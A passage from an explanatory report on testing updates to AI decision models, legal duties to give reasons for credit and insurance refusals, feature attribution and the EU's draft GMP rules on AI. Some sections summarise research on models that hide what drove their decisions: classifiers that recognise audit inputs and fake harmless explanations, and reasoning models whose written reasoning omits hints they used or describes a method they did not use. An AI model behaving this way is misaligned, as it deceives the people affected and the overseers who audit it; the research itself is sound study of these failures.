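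Xie and colleagues also retrained the same encoder on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added layer and the order of the training examples. On a paraphrase detection task, average accuracy stayed at exactly 86.03%, but 4.17% of cases flipped from right to wrong, so the same share must have flipped from wrong to right. An encoder may give a letter the same label every time it runs, but retraining it can change that label.

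Ma and colleagues studied a similar problem with rented models. They had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models label comments and software discussions as toxic or not, using four prompts at temperature zero, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as an update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In the software discussions, toxic examples made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of these new errors. Average accuracy would not have shown that the errors were concentrated in the cases the system is meant to catch.

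The best prompt also changed between versions. One update cut accuracy by 9.6% with the shortest prompt and raised it by 5.1% with a prompt that included examples. A firm that tests a new model only with its old prompt may therefore reject a good replacement. If it rewrites the prompt, however, it has changed two parts and must test them together. The study covered a single task and used GPT-3.5 models, which are long obsolete.

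Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same pattern in much newer models. They tested three upgrades in the sequence from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model 900 public test questions 50 times each. The repetition let them tell whether a model had reliably got worse on a question or had just been unlucky. They found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark. Where the total score rose, by up to 7.3 points, the newer model was reliably worse on as many as 8.3% of questions.

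One remedy is to predict which live cases the old model would get right and the new model will get wrong, and to send only those to a person or to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this on six updates of downloadable models. On multiple-choice questions, which resemble the claims sorter's task, the new model's own confidence was the best predictor, but it worked well only when the researchers already knew that the old model had been right. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a newly wrong case as riskier than a case that wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On one large benchmark, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 with that knowledge and 0.59 to 0.63 without it, and an insurer handling live claims doesn't have it. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, the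 clearest gain they describe was 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

### Training a model to keep the old answers

A firm that trains its own encoder can try to prevent negative flips. Xie and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = errors on the labels + α × (distance between new and old scores)

The distance grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old model's, and α sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty applied only to cases where the new model was making a negative flip during training, so it did not learn to copy the old model's mistakes. When models were retrained with a new seed, this cut the average flip rate over seven tasks from 4.31% to 2.99%. A similar cut would reduce the insurer's 40 flips to about 28, just under its limit of 30.

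Training five copies and taking a majority vote did better still, at 1.90%, even though this method does not use the old model. Presumably many flips come from quirks of a single training run, which the vote cancels out. With a larger encoder, however, the penalty worked better than the vote. The vote also requires the insurer to store, hash and keep five models under change control.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a method that needs less computation: averaging the old and new parameters. If a parameter was 0.2 in the old model and is 0.6 in the new one, the blend might use 0.4. This cut negative flips by up to three times while keeping the new model's accuracy, but both models must have the same structure. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that gain new categories. Its method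 protects the lead that each old category has over its rivals, but according to the paper, the model may then learn the new categories less well. An insurer that added a fourth outcome, such as "request documents", would face that trade-off.

Similar methods exist for generative models. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on that reduces flips and keeps most of the accuracy gain, and *FlipGuard* (2024) constrains the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. Both require access to the model's parameters, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

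### When the answers vary

The arithmetic so far assumes that each version gives each letter one answer. A generative model may not, for the reasons in an earlier section, and then a single run per letter can miss an error. If a model gets a particular letter wrong with probability *q* on each run, the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a model gets a letter wrong 1% of the time, ten runs have a 9.6% chance of showing the error, and a hundred runs have a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes 299 runs. Running all 2,000 claims 299 times each would take about 600,000 requests, which would cost about $6,000 at one cent each. A 1% error rate still matters, because an insurer that receives 5,000 similar letters a year would get about 50 wrong.

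The insurer doesn't need 300 runs of every letter. Running 2,000 different letters once gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than running 20 letters a hundred times. Repeated runs identify the letters whose label changes, and there may not be many. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes rerunning 50 tasks for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a job in several steps. Scores on most tasks hardly changed between runs, but scores on the unstable tasks varied widely. The agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A sensible procedure is therefore to run every letter a few times, then use the remaining budget to rerun the letters whose label changed.

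If a model's answers vary between runs, flips also appear when nothing has changed. Suppose the old model's answer to 100 of the 2,000 letters is a coin toss. Comparing that model with itself would give the insurer about 25 negative and 25 positive flips. The insurer should run this comparison first, because 40 negative flips mean much less if the old version produces 25 against itself. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tests each question separately, running 2,000 questions ten times each on both models and dividing the change in accuracy on each question by the change that noise alone would typically cause. A result beyond ±1.96 counts as a real change. By that rule, chance alone would make roughly 50 of 2,000 unchanged questions look worse, so Xu and Wu add a correction for the number of questions.

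#### Pass marks on rates

A gate for a varying system has to set a rate, such as "right on at least 90% of runs", and allow for the uncertainty in measuring it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three verdicts, based on a confidence interval for the true rate. With a pass mark of 90% and 100 runs, they work like this:

| Right out of 100 | 95% interval for the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
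| 97 | 91.5% to 99.0% | Pass |
| 92 | 85.0% to 95.9% | Inconclusive |
| 80 | 71.1% to 86.7% | Fail |

A gate based only on the average would pass the middle row. Bhardwaj's scheme requires the firm to run more tests. If the budget runs out and the result is still inconclusive, a regulated firm should not release the new version yet.

Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the firm accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. For 50 scenarios and agents that cost $5 to $15 a run, one regression test would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In his experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear saved 78% of the runs. But those experiments covered only three scenarios, and their 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, so the savings are untested on expensive agents. He also reports savings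 of up to 100% from analysing runs that a firm has already recorded. Those recordings are useful for checking what the old version did, but they can't show how a new one will behave.

A model's ranking can depend on how strict the pass mark is. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% every time, the best result. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average single-run success and second on tasks solved in all 20 runs. An insurer gets one attempt per claim, so it should use the stricter measure, whereas a firm that writes marketing drafts can pick the best of several attempts.

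### Checking meaning and format

Comparing outputs character by character works for an encoder's label or a single generated token, but almost every new version would fail that test on longer text. The insurer can instead use a program to check that the output starts with one of the three labels, that a refusal cites a clause that exists in the policy, and that the amount matches the letter. *PromptPex* (2025) automates some of this by deriving rules from a prompt and generating test inputs designed to make the model break them.

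*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends testing how answers relate to each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to a letter. Changing the policyholder's name from Miller to Nguyen should not change the outcome, and deleting the sentence about the drip should not make a refusal more likely. These tests are as useful for an encoder as for a generative model.

Comparing the labels that two versions assign reveals little about how either reached its answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent sequences of actions, and notes that varying sequences complicate compliance audits. If an insurer has to justify refusals by the documents its system consulted, the test of a new version should cover its searches as well as its labels.

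For the quality of a written reason, firms often ask a second language model to act as judge. Judges make mistakes of their own, and these can hide a regression. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, from the software company Verint, compared several judges with human graders. On the company's own questions, the best judge accepted 90.5% of the answers that the graders found correct, and also 37.5% of those they found wrong. If *t* is the true share of correct answers, the judge therefore accepts

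0.905*t* + 0.375(1 − *t*)

An old model that is right 90% of the time would score 85.2%, and a new one that is right 80% of the time would score 79.9%, so a fall of ten points looks like a fall of about five. Casey and colleagues correct for this with a statistical model that also allows for the small number of answers their graders checked.

The team needed the correction to choose a successor to Claude 3 Haiku, which answered customer-service questions in a product with 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models had passed the company's checks on privacy, licensing, bias and cost. The team tested format first and eliminated both GPT-OSS models, which could not reliably produce the required structure. It then compared each remaining model's correctness with the old model's, using 90% intervals. Three models failed this comparison, and a fourth was too slow. A simple search for phrases such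 as "according to" then caught answers in the wrong style. The team chose two models because no single one covered every region and type of file.

The team's written rule was to eliminate models with a "measurable decrease" in correctness. Yet two of the three models that failed, Nova Lite and Gemma 3, had intervals that ran from about five points worse to six points better on the company's own questions. The team dropped them because it could not be confident that they were an improvement, which is a stricter rule. The stricter rule is better for regulated decisions because it requires evidence that the new model is an improvement, but it should be set before the results arrive. The comparison also used total correctness, so the published results don't show how many questions the old model answered correctly that the new models got wrong.

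Many developers do far less. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 5,139 code changes in public projects that mentioned moving off a retired model. Only 4.5% of them mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Some developers may have tested without saying so, and most of these projects are probably not in regulated sectors. Having a standing set of tests helps developers meet vendors' deadlines. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model, but a couple of weeks once it had such tests. How to define a regression when outputs vary is still an open problem, according to the research agenda *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026).

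### What the standard and the AI Act leave open

TS 4213 gives a firm the methods for most of the encoder's test. It defines accuracy and its alternatives, includes McNemar's test among the checks for significance, and calls for reliable labels and comparable preprocessing. A firm can follow all of this and still release a harmful version, because the specification doesn't set a level of performance that a claims sorter must reach. The insurer still has to decide how many negative flips are too many and how heavily to weigh a wrongful refusal. ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, a draft that will replace TS 4213, covers more kinds of prediction. It does not cover generated text, so the insurer could use it to test a generative model's label but would need another method for the reason the model gives.

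The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. This requirement applies from the same postponed dates as the Act's logging rules. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical levels. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is appropriate in 2027 may be too low by 2030 even if the model has not changed.

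"Consistently" here refers to the level of performance and does not require identical outputs. A credit model whose outputs varied between runs could therefore comply if its accuracy held steady, while a deterministic one could breach the article if its accuracy fell as applicants changed. The wording also does not cover negative flips. If claims-encoder 4.2 were a credit model, its provider could raise the declared accuracy from 95% to 96% without mentioning the 40 people in 2,000 whom the new version got wrong and the old one had got right.

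Article 15 suggests backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and keeping the previous release ready to run would be one example. More detail should come from prEN 18229-2, a European standard on accuracy and robustness. It was still a draft when Serbia's standards institute (ISS) closed its comment period in January 2026 (*prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, 2025). Until the final version appears, a lender has to choose its own measures and pass marks and be ready to defend them. If it signed off on them before the test and recorded the results beside them, that record is much better evidence than a single accuracy figure.

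## Giving reasons for a decision

A rejected loan applicant wants to know what counted against her and whether she can do anything about it. She can't learn either from the fact that the model is 95% accurate. Laws in the US and the EU entitle her to an answer, but they differ on who has to give it and how specific it must be.

### US credit applicants

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, as BankersOnline quotes it, does not let a lender give as its reason that she missed the lender's internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

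The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice has to mention it. The notice can be brief. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

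The reasons must also come from the step that the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring model and an employee then turned her down, the lender has to give the employee's reasons. If a fixed rule refused her automatically, the lender has to name the factor in that rule, so a lender with Earnest's old green-card rule would have to give immigration status as the reason. The lender also cannot simply copy the factors that lowered her credit bureau score, which a different law requires it to disclose.

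The CFPB used to give lenders guidance on what this meant for AI. Circular 2022-03 said that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that they could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample form if those reasons did not fit the case. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, according to BH Law PLLC.

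CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gives reducing compliance costs and enforcement as the main reasons. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. This may be a mistake for the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, because the numbers differ by one digit and the content is nearly identical. A lender should find the original before citing it.

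The duty to give reasons comes from the act and the regulation, so it does not depend on any circular. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination by effect, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. States can also still act, as Massachusetts did when it settled with Earnest two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars.

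### People in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

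Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's preamble, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the binding articles as more technical and seemingly narrower. The question reached the Court of Justice of the EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a phone contract worth €10 a month.

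The phone company had refused a contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

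The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see. The Court found that an Austrian law generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

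An insurer therefore could not answer a refused policyholder by sending her the parameters of claims-encoder 4.1. But the right under Article 15(1)(h) applies only when software decides alone. The policyholder with the burst pipe probably would not have this right, because the encoder sent the letter to adjuster 311, who inspected the floor and chose the amount. Somebody whose claim was refused automatically because the letter scored 0.96 for "refuse" probably would.

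The AI Act covers more of the decisions that people and software make together. Under *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers the Act's list of high-risk uses except critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

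The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the article is not in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. But the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until then, a lender could argue that the right exists but does not yet cover any system.

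Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a separate right to request a clear and comprehensible explanation of a lender's assessment, including its logic and risks, if the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The directive was due to apply from 20 November 2026.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations have to enable people to challenge a decision effectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a similar point to the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who argued in 2017 that even an accurate account of what raised or lowered a score is not meaningful to somebody who can't use it to contest the result. To meet this standard, a company must first find out what raised or lowered the score.

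### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution is the usual way to give reasons for a model's decision, and the best-known version comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a fair way to share a team's winnings among members who may work better together than alone. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his method to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and their program, SHAP, is now a standard tool.

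Take a model with *n* inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be its output when the inputs in a group *S* have the applicant's real values and all the others have baseline values, such as those of an average applicant. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when input *i* switches from its baseline value to its real one. That change can depend on which other inputs have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order of switching. The first bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

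A model with five inputs has 2⁵ = 32 groups of inputs, which a computer can evaluate quickly. If every token of the 438-token claim letter counts as an input, the number of groups has 132 digits. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of groups, often chosen at random. With random sampling, an encoder can give a letter the same score every time while the reasons given for that score change between runs, unless the insurer also fixes and records the explanation program's seed.

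A linear score needs no sampling. If the score is a constant plus each input *xᵢ* times a weight *wᵢ*, switching input *i* from its average to its real value always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other inputs are doing. Every term in the average is then identical, and the formula reduces to

φᵢ = *wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − average of *xᵢ*)

### A refused loan, from score to reasons

An invented lender accepts applicants who score at least 610 on this scorecard:

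```
score = 700
        +  4 x years in current job
        -  1 x percentage of credit card limit in use
        - 25 x late payments in the past two years
        -  2 x debt payments as a percentage of income
        +  3 x years of credit history
```

One applicant has been in her job for a year, uses 70% of her card limit, has made one late payment, spends 38% of her income on debts and has four years of credit history. Her score is 700 + 4 − 70 − 25 − 76 + 12 = 545, so the lender rejects her application.

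To find the reasons, the lender has to compare the applicant with others. Regulation B's commentary accepts two comparisons, one with the average of all applicants and one with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. For a linear score, both comparisons use the short formula above with different baselines.

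| Input | Applicant | All applicants, average | Points lost | Just above pass mark, average | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Card limit in use | 70% | 45% | 25 | 60% | 10 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Debt payments | 38% | 34% | 8 | 30% | 16 |
| Credit history, years | 4 | 10 | 18 | 9 | 15 |
| Score | 545 | 617 | 72 | 614 | 69 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first baseline produces "proportion of card limit in use" and "length of credit history", and the second produces "late payments" and "debt payments relative to income". The two notices have nothing in common, although the applicant, the scorecard and the score are the same. If the lender gives four reasons, the notices share three, but the first omits the late payment and the second omits her short time in the job. The commentary allows either method, so the lender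 ought to choose one in advance and write it into its procedures. Otherwise an employee could pick whichever list looks better in a particular case.

Following the Court of Justice's suggestion gives a different kind of answer. If the applicant had been using 5% of her card limit instead of 70%, she would have scored exactly 610 and got the loan. Without the late payment she would have scored 570 and still failed, even though that payment is the leading reason under the second baseline. This kind of answer does not require comparing her with an average applicant, but the lender must choose among many possible changes, and a sensible lender would choose one that she can make.

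### When attributions mislead

The scorecard is easy to explain because it has five meaningful inputs and the lender can calculate every contribution exactly. Explanation is harder when inputs are related to each other. Some versions of the Shapley method use these relationships to fill in missing inputs. If people with short credit histories tend to rent, these versions can assign points to renting even if the model doesn't use it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, 2020) describes this problem. A US lender using such a version could tell an applicant that renting counted against her when the model never scored it, which Regulation B does not allow.

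Related words cause a similar difficulty for text encoders. In the burst-pipe letter, the raw score for "refer" was 0.5 higher than the score for "pay". Suppose the insurer removes parts of the remark about the drip and runs the encoder again:

| Part of the remark left in the letter | "Refer" minus "pay" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.7 |
| Only "dripping" | −0.3 |
| Only "since before Christmas" | −0.7 |
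| Both | 0.5 |

The date has no effect alone but adds 0.8 when "dripping" is also present. The Shapley value of "dripping" is the average of its effect when it comes first (0.4) and when it comes second (1.2), which is 0.8. The value of the date is the average of 0 and 0.8, which is 0.4. A simpler method deletes one phrase at a time from the full letter and gives 1.2 for "dripping" and 0.8 for the date. A third method adds one phrase at a time to the stripped letter and gives 0.4 and 0. All three methods are reasonable, but only the first two give the date any effect.

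Real methods often disagree like this. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six popular methods on data that included loan applicants and news articles, and found that they often ranked different inputs highest for the same prediction. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had run into such disagreements at work. The data scientists had no principled way of resolving them, and many used the method they liked best.

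To find out which attribution methods work on text, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) created such cases by adding words to the training data that gave away the label. The trained models learned to rely on those words, so a good attribution method should have ranked them first. Some of the most popular set-ups did poorly even on simple planted words. On BERT, the encoder from the previous section, a method that others had considered too crude did remarkably well. It measures how much the score changes when the numbers representing each token change slightly. Before trusting any method with real letters, an insurer could run the same test by planting a word in a copy of its own training letters.

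A firm can also rig its explanations. SHAP and LIME, a similar program, work by feeding a model many artificial records. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that decided by race on real records but recognised the artificial ones and switched to a harmless input, which then appeared in the explanation as the main reason. An examiner who receives only a firm's attributions, without access to the model, can't rule this out.

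Even attributions produced in good faith may not tell the applicant what they want to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2024) proves that for neural networks and other flexible models, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether raising an input would raise the score. It also finds that defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it often works better.

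### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks firms should use models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because one that was always right could replace the model. If a simplified explanation agrees with a lender's network on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the network for the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't know which group she is in.

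Rudin argues that readable models are generally almost as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful fields, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts whether somebody will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some US courts use. Another comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked researchers to build a complex model of loan defaults and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best complex ones.

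Claim letters are a harder case because they have no fields. A scorecard based on individual words would probably treat "dripping since before Christmas" and "dripping when I got home" almost alike, so Rudin's argument is much stronger for loans than for letters. The insurer could use a neural network to extract a few facts, such as whether the letter mentions an earlier leak, and then apply a short list of rules to decide the claim. The policyholder could check the extracted facts against her own letter, which is far easier than checking a score. The network might still extract a wrong fact, and nobody would know exactly why.

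A readable model may also help its users less than expected. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw a transparent model with two inputs, and others had a more complex model or one with hidden workings. People were better at predicting the simple, transparent model's output but no better at judging when to follow it. Those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. An adjuster who can read all the rules may likewise overlook that they don't fit a particular claim.

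On balance, the case for readable models is sound for credit, where the law requires accurate reasons and the loss of predictive accuracy is small. Using a readable model still requires choosing a baseline, as the refused loan shows.

### What a generative model writes about its own answer

Suppose a generative model returns "Refer. The customer mentions a drip before Christmas, and the policy excludes slow leaks". The second sentence is only more output, although it looks like the reason the law requires. Training on human writing makes the model likely to give a sensible-sounding reason whether or not it matches the calculation behind "Refer". In this example, the model produced the label first, so the sentence after it can't have influenced the decision.

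Even if the model writes its reasoning first, the label can depend on parts of the letter that the reasoning never mentions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how often this happens. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a value hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

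Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint it was given 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. When the hint was something the model should not have used, such as an answer it had apparently obtained without permission, the figures fell to 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning averaged about 2,100 tokens when it left out the hint and about 1,400 when it included it, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

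If the hint had been a loan applicant's surname or postcode, three out of four of Claude's explanations would have given the auditor a long, plausible argument for the decision and left out what changed it.

Both models are now obsolete, and there is some contrary evidence. The evaluation group METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the Anthropic hints were too easy, because a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require several steps, those steps nearly always appeared in the reasoning. This is encouraging for monitoring long and difficult tasks, but it helps the insurer less, since a model can probably sort a claim letter into one of three outcomes, or react to a surname, without any written steps.

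Interpretability tools, which trace calculations inside a network, can sometimes directly check a model's account of how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method, writing that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

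The same tools let researchers suppress an internal feature they have found and see whether the answer changes. A bank could in principle look for a feature that represents an applicant's ethnicity, suppress it and rerun the application. This can show more than attribution does, since a postcode can indicate ethnicity without any single word stating it. But Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that understanding even a short prompt took a few hours of human work. Lenders that refuse thousands of people a week can't produce notices that way. If a vendor hosts the model, only the vendor has the parameters needed for such a trace.

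A lender that uses a generative model should therefore not present the model's explanation in a refusal notice as a record of how the decision was made. It could treat the explanation as a guess and test it.

### Testing a reason by changing the input

The insurer can test whether the remark about the drip explains the burst-pipe referral by deleting it and running claims-encoder 4.1 again, which takes a few seconds. If the raw scores for "pay", "refer" and "refuse" change from 1.1, 1.6 and −0.5 to 1.5, 0.8 and −0.5, their shares become 0.61, 0.30 and 0.08, and "pay" comes first. The letter would still go to an adjuster, because the insurer pays without a visit only when the share for "pay" is above 0.90.

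The method correctly attributed the entire swing in the scores from "pay" to "refer" to the two phrases in that remark. But those phrases do not explain the referral, because the insurer would have referred the claim even without the drip. The insurer referred it because the encoder's confidence was below the cut-off for automatic payment, so a manager's choice of that cut-off is part of the reason.

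Because the encoder is deterministic, any difference between its two runs must come from the deleted remark. A generative model that scores the three labels in one pass, on the insurer's own machine, allows the same test. If the model samples its answers at random, the insurer has to run both versions of the letter many times to separate the effect of the remark from chance.

Replaying the original letter would not have uncovered any of this. The encoder would have returned 0.58 for "refer" on every run, which confirms that the record is accurate but does not explain the score. To explain a deterministic encoder's decision, someone still has to vary the input, choose a fair comparison and account for the insurer's own rules.

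## Rules that restrict models by type, and rules that go by consequence

The insurer can sort its claim letters with an encoder or a generative model, since no rule forbids either. European drug makers may soon have less choice, because EU regulators have drafted rules that would bar whole types of model from critical manufacturing decisions, however well those models performed in tests. US bank regulators also separate models by type, but only to decide which ones their guidance covers. One of these regulators has since advised its examiners to look at the harm a system could do.

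### Europe's draft Annex 22

Drug makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), which the European Commission explains in a set of guidelines with numbered annexes. Annex 11 covers computerised systems. In July 2025 the Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on Annex 22, a six-page addition about AI. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had written it with PIC/S.

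PIC/S's draft covers models trained on data and used in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic models in these applications. Models that keep learning in use, or that might give different outputs for identical inputs, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The same applies to generative AI and large language models. Firms may use generative models in less critical work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

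The draft's exclusion of generative models doesn't exactly match the determinism rule that the draft derives it from. A firm that runs its own generative model with suitable software can get identical text every time. The draft would still exclude that model by name, even though it would be static and deterministic. An image classifier that shares a busy server might give scores that differ in the last digits, so a strict inspector could find that it doesn't meet the draft's definition of deterministic.

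Although each tablet passes the camera only once, repeatable outputs help manufacturers trace faults. If a pharmacist finds a cracked tablet in a sealed pack, the manufacturer can run the stored photograph again. If the classifier accepts the tablet a second time, the model is at fault. If it rejects the tablet, the fault probably lies elsewhere, for example in the arm that pushes rejected tablets off the belt. Repeatability also makes old test results more useful. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes validation as a claim about continuity, because past tests count as evidence only if the system running tomorrow is close enough to the one that was tested.

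### What a tablet inspection system would have to show

Suppose a firm wants to replace its tablet inspectors, who look for cracks, chips, stains and misprints, with a camera and a frozen classifier. The draft requires the classifier to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm must first measure how well its inspectors perform. It could mix tablets with known defects into ordinary ones and record the share the inspectors catch, say 98%. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured this.

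Next, an expert in the process has to describe in writing what the classifier is for and what inputs it will receive, including rare variations. Such an expert also sets the pass marks. The firm must approve the description and the pass marks before the test begins. Where it makes sense, the firm also divides the inputs into groups, for example by type of defect or by factory, and may set a different pass mark for each.

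The draft calls for enough test items in every group for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. To be 95% confident that the classifier beats the inspectors' 98% detection rate, the firm needs to test it on 149 cracked tablets without a miss, or 236 with one miss. A classifier that caught exactly 98% of cracked tablets would catch 149 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049. Four types of defect at two factories make eight groups, so the firm needs 1,888 defective tablets if it allows for one miss in each group.

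If one tablet in 10,000 is cracked, staff would have to go through about 2.4 million to find 236. Cracking some on purpose is much easier. But the draft advises against generating test data, giving generative AI as an example, and doesn't make clear whether a tablet cracked by hand counts as generated. A firm would want to settle that with its inspector before cracking any.

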